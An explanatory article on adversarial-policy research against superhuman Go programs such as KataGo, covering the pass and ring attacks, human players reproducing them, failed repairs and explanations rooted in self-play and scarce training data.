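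KataGo's networks are public, so anyone can run a copy and look up its move probabilities and forecasts for any position. Wang and colleagues gave their adversary the same access, but it couldn't read the numbers inside KataGo's network. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the adversary learned.

Wang and colleagues were looking for a specific weakness in KataGo, so they wanted an adversary that took little compute to train and lost to players whom KataGo beats. Training KataGo for another year might also produce a program that beats today's KataGo, but that program would just be a stronger player.

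The training loop is much like KataGo's own, except that the adversary plays the victim instead of a copy of itself. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's moves would teach it to imitate the player it is supposed to beat.

The researchers changed the tree search too. In self-play, the search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the program does. The adversary's search instead draws the opponent's replies from the victim's policy network, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a move wins (+1) unless the victim finds one particular defence, after which the victim wins (−1), and the victim's network gives that defence a probability of 2%. An ordinary search that recognised the defence would concentrate on it and value the move at close to −1. The adversary's search values it at

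$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-1) = 0.96$$

so it sets the trap.

This method models the victim as if it chose moves directly from its network, without searching. The researchers also tried running the victim's whole search at each of its turns, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the victim's, and used about a fiftieth of the computation per position. It started with random weights, so a strong opponent would have beaten it almost every time. The researchers therefore trained it first against older versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. The adversary could also learn from games it lost, because its training included KataGo's extra targets, such as which player ends up owning each point.

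### Tricking KataGo into passing

*Pass attack*, a page on the team's website, describes the first trick the adversary found. The adversary takes one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before it has secured its territory. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The adversary gets points for its corner, but KataGo gets none for its much larger empty area because the adversary's stray stones border it, so KataGo loses.

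This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train that network. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After placing its last stone, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

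Many Go players thought the adversary was winning on a technicality. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on LessWrong, several pointed out that two people would agree that the stray stones were dead, and KataGo would win. Some suspected that the researchers had scored the games under rules KataGo had not trained on.

That suspicion was mostly wrong. KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and its training games often used this kind of scoring, except that a player didn't have to capture dead stones inside territory whose walls the opponent couldn't capture even if the player kept passing. KataGo's walls in the published games weren't that secure, so it would have lost under its training rules as well. The researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. One critic withdrew the claim after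 looking up the definition of a secure wall.

The passing attack is weak evidence about KataGo as people normally run it. Without search, KataGo's network is about as strong as a top-100 European player, which isn't superhuman, and few people use it that way. A little search lets KataGo check what happens if both players pass. The adversary won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it modelled KataGo's search exactly, but only 8% against 16 visits and none against 32. Wu reported that he could reproduce the mistake with the bare network but not with even a tiny amount of search.

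The researchers then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. With 2,048 visits each, the defended version won 461 of 1,000 games against the ordinary one, so the ban hardly affected KataGo's strength. But it added a weakness in a seki, a standoff in which the player who moves first loses stones. The right move there may be to pass, which the defended version can't do.

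### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against defended versions of KataGo, starting with an early network that used no search and ending with the strongest network at 131,072 visits per move. The new adversary learned to get KataGo to build a cyclic group, a connected ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, and then to surround the ring from outside and capture it. This trick has nothing to do with passing or scoring.

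Pelrine, a member of the team, analysed a typical game move by move in *Game analysis*. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and an earlier version of this adversary played White.

- **Move 9.** White has opened so badly that KataGo already puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
- **Move 20.** White starts a small group in one quarter of the board that a strong player would consider dead. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines and leaves KataGo the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because KataGo often ignores moves in areas where it is already strong.
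- **Move 74.** White begins to use its "dead" stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it gradually surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, which link up into a ring.
- **Move 189.** White closes the trap. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find.
- **Move 298.** The game ends, and White wins by 83.5 points.

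Capturing a ring of 40 stones swings the score by about 80 points, because one player loses about 40 points and the other gains them. The stones inside the ring, which KataGo had counted as dead, also survive.

KataGo typically forecasts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game. The forecast often collapses only one move before the capture. In another game, which KataGo played with 4,096 visits, the forecast repeatedly jumped from one extreme to the other:

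| Move | KataGo's forecast of its own chance |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273, during a ko fight. A ko can change who is actually ahead from one move to the next, but the adversary's own forecasts in this game changed much more slowly, so the ko alone doesn't account for the swings.

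About 40% of the way through training, before it settled on rings, the adversary was luring KataGo into building one large group with few liberties, surrounded by ko fights and stones that KataGo could have captured. This beat the strongest network without search, but almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. KataGo could usually still save the group until just before the capture, so a short search was enough to find the threat. Rings became the main method about halfway through training, and toward the end the adversary learned to create positions where the ring was already lost several moves before the capture.

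### More search helps, but not enough

The final adversary used 600 visits per move in these tests.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended KataGo | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Ordinary KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Ordinary KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

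Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman somewhere beyond 128 visits, so the last four rows are well above that level. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even 58% would be remarkable for an opponent this weak.

These results also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how much the best possible counter-strategy gains against it beyond the value of the game under perfect play. Averaged over both colours, that value is zero, because one colour's win is the other's loss. If the adversary played each colour equally often, its 97.3% win rate gives an average reward of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. The maximum is 1, so KataGo at 4,096 visits is nearly as exploitable as possible.

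Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but fewer than 2% as many games. Each game took a lot of computation because the victim was searching so much by the end of training. An earlier version of the adversary was nearly as good. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's own summary, reports that it won 94 of 100 games after training with about 8% of the computation used for KataGo.

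More search improves KataGo's judgement of the rings, and doesn't only make KataGo harder for the adversary to predict. Pelrine tested this on ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each its last chance to win. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten. It found a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

The adversary partly made up for this by setting longer traps. In a sample of games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it happened. In games that a more fully trained adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. With a longer trap, as with a long ladder, KataGo has to search further ahead to find the capture.

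The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits to find the right move. That is about a hundred times more than programs typically use in tournaments against each other, but KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions. The researchers had deliberately picked positions from lost games, so KataGo won't necessarily fail this badly in every ring position.

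### Losing to a novice

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the ring-building adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points with either colour, according to *Human games*, another page on the team's site.

The team also put the ring-building adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

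The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals (along with most amateurs) beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't express this non-transitivity. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at around 4,500 with only 512 visits, when the top human player had 3,845. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would put the adversary above 5,100, even though a beginner can beat it.

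When the adversary played people, it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, so it had the wrong model of its opponent. The researchers doubt that a better model would have helped much, since the adversary often struggles even against other versions of KataGo. An early, far weaker KataGo network resists the final attack better than the strongest one does. When far ahead, the early network makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group under attack. Pelrine's analysis suggests that it does this without recognizing the threat.

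One critic in the LessWrong discussion suggested that the result was unsurprising, since textbooks already teach that simple self-play can produce exploitable players. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that games like Go become more transitive as players get better, which would make circles like this one rare at KataGo's level. The team also replied that most machine-learning experts they had asked expected the attack to fail. Theory allowed for a weakness but didn't predict that a novice-level player could exploit it almost every time.

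### Other programs and human attackers

The researchers next tried the adversary on two other programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs searched heavily, using up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF. The adversary's search still modeled each opponent as KataGo, so it kept mispredicting their replies. These win rates are low, but an ordinary 17-kyu player would have essentially no chance of winning even one game.

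AlphaZero seems to have been exploitable too. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero for Go. They won 90% of games when the replica used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica's strength at 800 visits was between top-300 human level and slightly superhuman, so this result is less clear-cut than their own against KataGo.

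Pelrine's games were a stronger test of whether the weakness is general. He studied the adversary's game records and then played without any help from a computer. His method has four parts:

1. Build a small group and let the program surround it, or lure it into doing so, which creates the ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture certain before the program notices and defends.
4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

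In one game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had set up the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned after move 210. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits.

On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the research team and the strongest bot available there at the time. He captured the bot's ring of stones in the remaining game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave it three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or program. In the nine-stone game, the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. His own encirclement of the bot's ring still had many gaps at move 141, but the bot used none of them and resigned after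 move 227.

In TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, Pelrine says the method is "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn. He distracted the program with moves elsewhere while he closed the loop, which he thought a human would easily have spotted. A forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), mentions that a 5-kyu player, a fairly ordinary club player, also reported success. Others have since used rings to beat further programs. *Vision transformer*, also on the team's site, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable, as well as ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

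Unlike Lee Sedol in game 4, Pelrine started with a tested plan, but he could carry it out without consulting his opponents' networks. An attacker could therefore learn a method on a public program and use it against a private one.

Wu already knew about part of the problem. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalls testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo in 2020 or 2021, and finding that all of them misjudged rings. But rings are very uncommon in normal play, and nobody knew that an opponent could produce them game after game. The research team learned of the weakness only after its adversary had found it.

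### What happens at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for the mistake inside KataGo's network. They made pairs of almost identical positions, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. One pair differed only in the colour of a single stone. The change didn't affect which groups were alive or what the best moves were, and it altered the score by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

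They then compared the network's activations for the two positions, layer by layer. Each layer has 256 channels, each a 19 × 19 grid with one number per board point. The activations were fairly similar through layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board.

Two further checks link those channels to the ring. The same channels still stood out, though less strongly, when the researchers used a ring that was safe for other reasons. They showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken in both positions and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone.

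The team also compared the original network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. In a position with a complete ring, the two networks differed most clearly in the same channels that breaking the ring affects.

The channels at layer 26 may only pass on an earlier error, since the retrained network had already begun to diverge from the original around layer 16, and more sharply from about layer 21. The researchers suggest intervening on those channels as a possible next step. If KataGo then evaluated rings correctly, that would be much better evidence that the channels cause the mistake.

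### Is KataGo still superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer about the attack, takes the strict view that a program isn't superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it repeatedly. Scientific American quotes Adam Gleave, one of the team's leaders, as saying that they had started to use the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

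Wu's wording fits the evidence best. A strong player will still almost certainly lose an ordinary game against KataGo. Nobody plays like the adversary by accident, because it means giving up most of the board for a hundred moves or more. But the attack shows that a program that beats every professional doesn't necessarily play well in every position, since KataGo misses moves in the ring positions that a beginner might find.

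Most of what people have learned from these programs also remains valid. The studies of professional play rated only the first 30 or 60 moves of each game, before a ring like the one in Pelrine's example would normally form. KataGo's preference for the early 3-3 invasion doesn't depend on how it evaluates rings either. A player reviewing a game with KataGo has reason to doubt its evaluation mainly when a large group loops around and connects to itself.

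The researchers attacked only Go programs, not chess or shogi programs, and they say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo's developers have since trained it on rings, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new ring attacks still beat it.

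## Attempts to repair KataGo and explanations of the fault

Forbidding KataGo to pass early stopped the first attack, but the ring attack has been much harder to prevent. KataGo's developer and the researchers behind the attack tried three repairs between 2022 and 2024, and a newly trained adversary beat each of them. How these repairs failed is some of the best evidence about what causes the fault.

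### Training on hand-made rings

In mid-December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. He wrote the positions by hand, following the adversary's strategy. KataGo still played both sides for the same reward, so only the starting positions changed. When Go players online found other kinds of ring, he added positions with those, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

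Two months later, Wu described the first effects in *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 online discussion of the attack. In many ring positions, KataGo's move probabilities and forecasts had changed greatly and were still improving from one network to the next.

Wang and colleagues report that the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 32 visits per move, and about 6% of 2,050 games when the network hardly searched. They then trained the adversary against the repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s. After that, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

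KataGo searched more in the games that produced the 47% than in those that produced the 0%. More search makes it harder to beat, so the comparison if anything understates how far the adversary recovered. But the repair did increase the compute needed for the attack. The original adversary had needed 2,223 GPU-days to reach 97%, and the retraining took about half as much again for half the win rate. Wang and colleagues thought a lot more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical.

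Tom Tseng and four colleagues, most of them from the same team, tested later networks that had received more than twice as much training on rings. Their paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, came out as a preprint in 2024 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

### A gift of two stones

To find out whether KataGo had other weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to build rings. They trained it against KataGo's December 2023 network, using 6% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits per move, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate KataGo becomes superhuman.

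Its method, the gift attack, has nothing to do with rings:

1. KataGo plays a needless move that lets the adversary capture two stones.
2. The adversary captures both with a single stone.
3. KataGo now needs to capture that stone, but doing so would put the board back exactly as it was before the gift. A rule called positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board.
4. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that, without the recapture, one of its dead groups comes back to life.

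The gift is an odd mistake because even a legal recapture gains nothing and only returns the board to where it was. A human player would avoid the problem by connecting the stones.

Wu examined the network's output in these positions and reported the results in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work. The predictions didn't change when he switched to a different superko rule. He pointed out that the exact rule matters in almost no Go positions, and that the same shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as safe and never learned the exception. KataGo's input marks moves that superko forbids, but presumably only after the two stones have been captured.

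The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects errors involving the rings. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against the December 2023 network playing with one visit. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack requires more precision as KataGo searches more, and people find it hard to learn.

### Larger rings

The December 2023 network was also still vulnerable to rings. Tseng and colleagues retrained the ring-building adversary against it, and the adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and from the gift attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained another adversary, which builds a bigger, oblong ring. This adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

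That adversary started from the retrained adversary of 2023 and needed only about 290 more GPU-days of training, whereas KataGo's training had by then used around 41,500. An attacker who already has a working adversary can therefore adapt it to a repaired network with a small fraction of the compute used to train either one.

The May 2024 network seems to be the latest KataGo network with a published test of this kind. KataGo's training has continued since then, and its developers have released networks with a different design, the transformer. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says the new networks make fewer misreads in complicated fights, but the company sells Go analysis, and its claim is about ordinary analysis and doesn't mention rings. Shin Jinseo spent months studying KataGo before their match in July 2026, according to The Korea Times, but he played ordinary Go, so his two wins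 don't show whether the fault remains. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the rings that someone has thought of, so for the second repair Tseng and colleagues let an adversary find the positions. They began with the 2022 version of KataGo and the adversary that had beaten it. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the new KataGo until it won most games or used up its compute budget.

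After nine rounds, the repaired KataGo could usually beat every adversary it had trained against with at least 16 visits. It rarely won all its games, which is surprising given how badly the adversaries play. But the adversary from the last round, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It found another ring attack and won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computation as the repaired KataGo. At 4,096 visits, it won 4%. The nine rounds therefore gave protection against this adversary, as long as KataGo searched long enough.

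The repair also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 KataGo won 66% of games against the repaired version, a lead of about 115 Elo. Wu's own repair used far fewer attack positions, partly to avoid this.

All nine adversaries captured rings. The rings differed in size and position, and especially in the stones inside them. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one version didn't carry over reliably to the next.

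### Replacing the network's design

Every program known to be vulnerable to the ring attack appeared to use a convolutional network. A single transformer layer can combine information from any points on the board, not just neighbouring ones. If convolutions caused the fault, a transformer should not have it.

To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program through self-play, without using any games from KataGo. It won two of three games against professionals. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at that setting.

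The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, though it had trained only against KataGo. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 × 11 board, where no two points are far apart.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* at first seems to suggest the opposite. Ju and colleagues trained two ten-block networks, one purely convolutional and one that includes three transformer blocks. They had each network take over 30 times from each of 24 positions in which the original adversary had already set up a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of the games and the mixed one lost 24%.

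The mixed network clearly evaluates those rings better, but it played only the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The all-transformer program also did well against that adversary, losing 2.5% of its games, but it did worse after the researchers retrained the attack. The 24% figure therefore doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

### How much harder the attacks became

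Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for calling a program robust. A program fails the first, human robustness, if someone of ordinary skill could take over at a few chosen moments and consistently get a much better result. None of the repaired programs passes, because an amateur facing a ring attack can capture the group inside the ring before the ring is lost.

The second standard is how much computation an attacker needs for training. An attacker who used as much as the victim's developers did could expect to train an equally strong program and win about half the games, so an attack is interesting when it needs much less. The third standard is how quickly extra search protects the victim. The table lists the strongest attacks on each repair.

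| Victim | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | not reported | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network did worse than the December 2023 one at both levels of search, but the extra training may not have harmed it. Each network faced a different adversary, and a better one might have done just as well against the December network.

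The transformer's row may overstate its robustness by the second standard. Training the adversary took 2,632 GPU-days, more than four times the 563 used to train the transformer, but 2,223 of the adversary's GPU-days went into training it against the old KataGo. Adapting it to the transformer took about 410, less than the transformer's own training. The transformer had also trained very briefly compared with KataGo.

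Sixteen times more search reduced the adversary's win rate in every case where both figures are available, but never to near zero. This is little improvement for so much search, given that the program beats professionals with less than a hundredth of the 65,536 visits.

### Counting liberties around a ring

Before anyone had tested a transformer, Wu suggested in *Go has been un-solved* how a convolutional network might go wrong. The network has to count a group's liberties to judge whether the group is in danger. Each convolutional layer passes information only one point further, so a natural method is to pass a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to its western neighbour.

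This works when the group is a line or branches like a tree, because a count that moves away from a stone never returns to it. In a ring, the count can travel all the way round to its starting point. Suppose a ring of 40 stones has only two liberties left. The total after one lap is two, but unless the count also carries a record of where it has been, the next lap adds the same two liberties again. The 2022 KataGo had 40 blocks with about two convolutions each, which was enough for a second lap. The total would then be four, and the ring would look safer than it is.

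The real network may use different calculations, but Wu had evidence that the closed loop matters. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's evaluation became normal. This happened whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble. A few layers are enough to cover the whole shape, and small rings are very common in training games.

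Another participant objected that this explanation must be incomplete, because KataGo solves many life-and-death problems in which a surrounding group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so they support his explanation. He was more than 70% confident that convolutions and scarce data together were the main cause.

The transformer result is evidence against the convolutional part of that account. A transformer doesn't have to pass a count from neighbour to neighbour, yet it has the same weakness. One commenter who had also suspected convolutions admitted in the later discussion that he had been wrong.

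A broader version of Wu's idea could still be correct. A network of any design might learn a shortcut for judging groups that works in almost every game but fails on large rings. The mixed network's better results suggest that the design affects how bad the shortcut is. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

### Too few rings to learn from

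Wu estimates that large rings that aren't safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A shortcut that fails only on large rings would therefore hardly worsen the network's performance in training, while a correct method would take up capacity that the network could use for common positions.

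The first repair supports this, because starting a few tenths of a percent of games from ring positions was enough to change KataGo's predictions within two months. If self-play had already been producing such positions at that rate, the additions shouldn't have made so much difference. Similarly, AlphaZero struggled with chess fortresses but solved most of the puzzles once its self-play games started from them.

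KataGo kept losing after more than a year of training on rings, which their scarcity alone doesn't explain. Wu's later explanation, in *Beyond the Board*, is that there are very many kinds of ring. He lists about ten factors that can affect a fight, including the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, how many liberties each group has, whether a ko is involved and whether the inner group is alive. Ten factors with only two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations, more than the 800 games that make up 0.08% of a million.

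Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play explores them reasonably well. What KataGo learns from them doesn't transfer well enough to fights that involve a ring. Wu expects any one adversary to find a couple of the remaining gaps more or less by chance and stop searching once it wins.

This also explains why some earlier repairs succeeded. Go programs used to mishandle ladders and a complicated corner sequence called the Flying Dagger. *Go has been un-solved*, by members of the research team, notes that targeted countermeasures stopped opponents from reliably winning by exploiting these weaknesses. The Flying Dagger starts from one particular arrangement of stones, whereas a ring can form almost anywhere and in any size.

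### Is self-play to blame?

Convolutions are not the sole cause of the fault, and Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining one. A program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore, and both copies can misjudge rings in the same way. If neither copy tries to capture a ring, neither loses games because of the error.

Ju and colleagues trained two networks on a million human games from a Go server rather than on self-play, and the convolutional one still lost 70% of its games from ring positions. Some of those losses may reflect a small network taking over in a difficult position, but the result suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the fault. Human games, like self-play games, contain few large rings, so scarce data can explain the fault in both kinds of network.

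The broadest explanation is that deep learning in general produces this kind of failure. KataGo has trained on far more ring positions than any amateur has seen, but a person can learn the idea from one explanation and apply it to rings of every shape. Similarly, training image classifiers on known attacks only partly protects them against new ones. This explanation is hard to test because every superhuman Go program relies on a neural network, so none can serve as a comparison.

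The explanation that fits the evidence best is therefore that KataGo trained on too few ring positions, and what it learned about one kind of ring transferred poorly to others. Self-play contributes because it produces few of these positions, and the network's design affects how well it learns from them. A good test would be to train KataGo on a much larger and more varied set of ring positions and see whether a new adversary still wins.

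### What self-play guarantees in theory

There is a mathematical reason to hope that self-play would remove such weaknesses. It concerns exploitability, which for a player using strategy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\sigma}\,u(\sigma,\pi) - v$$

where $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average reward that an opponent using strategy $\sigma$ gets against $\pi$, and $v$ is the value of the game under perfect play. A player with an exploitability of zero may not win by much, but no opponent can do better against it than perfect play allows.

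In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so $v$ is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%.

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

The best reply is to always play paper, which wins an average of 0.1 per game against this player, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. Someone who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

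Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by always finding the best reply to its latest version. It goes from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, but every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

In an idealised form of self-play called fictitious play, which Brown described in 1951, the program instead finds the best reply to the average of everything it has played so far. It still switches between rock, paper and scissors, but its average approaches a third of each. In any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy likewise approaches a Nash equilibrium and its exploitability approaches zero.

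Go is a game of this kind, but actual training differs from the ideal in three ways:

- Fictitious play needs the exact best reply at every step. Training only adjusts the network slightly in a direction that reduces its error on recent games.
- It averages over the whole history. AlphaZero generates games with its latest network and trains on a window of recent ones.
- The best reply has to exploit mistakes in any position that an opponent could bring about. In training, the network learns mainly from positions that its own copies reach.

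The first two differences could lead to circling, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, a participant in *Go has been un-solved* imagined that KataGo would learn to avoid rings in one corner, the adversary would move to the next, and KataGo would forget what it had learned about the first corner while learning about the second.

In the nine-round experiment, however, later versions of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and later adversaries could usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo. KataGo kept its defenses against old attacks, partly because its training window was large enough to include games from every round. It lost because each new attack led to positions it hadn't learned, so the third difference probably matters most for the rings.

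Rock-paper-scissors is also a limited model for Go because its players have to randomise, since any fixed choice loses to something. Go players see the whole board and take turns, and every position has at least one best move that works against any opponent. KataGo could become unexploitable without being unpredictable if it played the right move in enough positions.

### Failures in other programs and games

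Timbers and colleagues designed their attack on the AlphaZero replica to estimate its exploitability. The replica's exploitability, calculated the same way as KataGo's, is at least 0.80 without search and at least 0.30 with 800 visits.

Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo by altering the position it was given. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack added two stones, chosen so that KataGo with 800 visits estimated nearly the same chance of winning as before. With fewer than 50 visits, KataGo then played poorly. This shows that the network can misjudge positions that are close to normal ones, but it's weaker evidence about actual games. An opponent can't place KataGo's stones, and one who could would have easier ways to win. The altered history also implies that KataGo had just chosen a strange move.

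Self-play has also produced exploitable players outside board games. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. The adversaries often won by causing small changes in the robots' movements. But the robots were worse than people at these tasks, so their failures might have come from a general lack of skill. This doubt was one reason researchers attacked KataGo next.

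The children's game Nim shows a different limit. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There is a simple rule for working out who is winning. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. With perfect play on both sides, the player to move loses if every count is even and wins otherwise.

For heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the binary numbers are 011, 101 and 110. Every column has two ones, so the player to move is losing. If you add one counter to the last heap, making it 7 (111), the same player can win by removing that counter. If one heap is hidden and you know nothing about it, you can't tell from the others who is ahead, so judging most of the board correctly doesn't help.

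Bei Zhou and Søren Riis, in *Impartial Games* (2022), found that AlphaZero-style training can learn Nim with a few heaps, but that progress slows dramatically as the number of heaps grows. Winning at Nim depends on an even-or-odd rule, which networks are known to have trouble learning from examples. Large rings resemble Nim in that one stone can decide whether the loop is closed. But KataGo improved quickly on rings once it saw more of them, while the Nim network struggles even though every game follows the rule, so the two failures probably have different main causes.

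### Proposed remedies

In their nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to train KataGo to resist them. One remedy is therefore to develop faster methods of attack, so that developers could train KataGo against many more kinds of ring. KataGo might then learn what the rings have in common, or at least have fewer weaknesses for an attacker to find.

Another is population training, in which a program learns against a collection of players. In one version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the trainer finds the mixture of players that is hardest for anyone in the collection to exploit, trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a collection that starts with rock adds paper, because paper beats rock. The best mixture of rock and paper is pure paper, so the next player added is scissors.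 With all three in the collection, the best mixture is a third of each, and no new player can beat it.

DeepMind used a related league of players to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. Zahavy and colleagues trained a varied team of chess players, which also widens the range of opponents, though their aim was to solve more puzzles, not to resist attacks. A population would help KataGo only if some members discovered rings, which took the original adversary more than 2,000 GPU-days against a single fixed victim.

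DeepNash, another DeepMind program, is trained differently. Perolat and colleagues built it in 2022 for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. According to Tseng and colleagues, Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. During training, DeepNash is penalized for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once its play settles down, the new strategy becomes the reference and the process repeats. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, this moves the program toward the equilibrium instead of letting it circle around.

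If KataGo mishandles rings mainly because it rarely meets them in training, DeepNash's method doesn't address the cause. The program would still learn from games against itself, so large rings might remain just as rare. Population training seems more promising because it can include players trained to find positions that the main program handles badly. Neither group of researchers had tried PSRO or DeepNash on KataGo's rings, and both list them only as future work.

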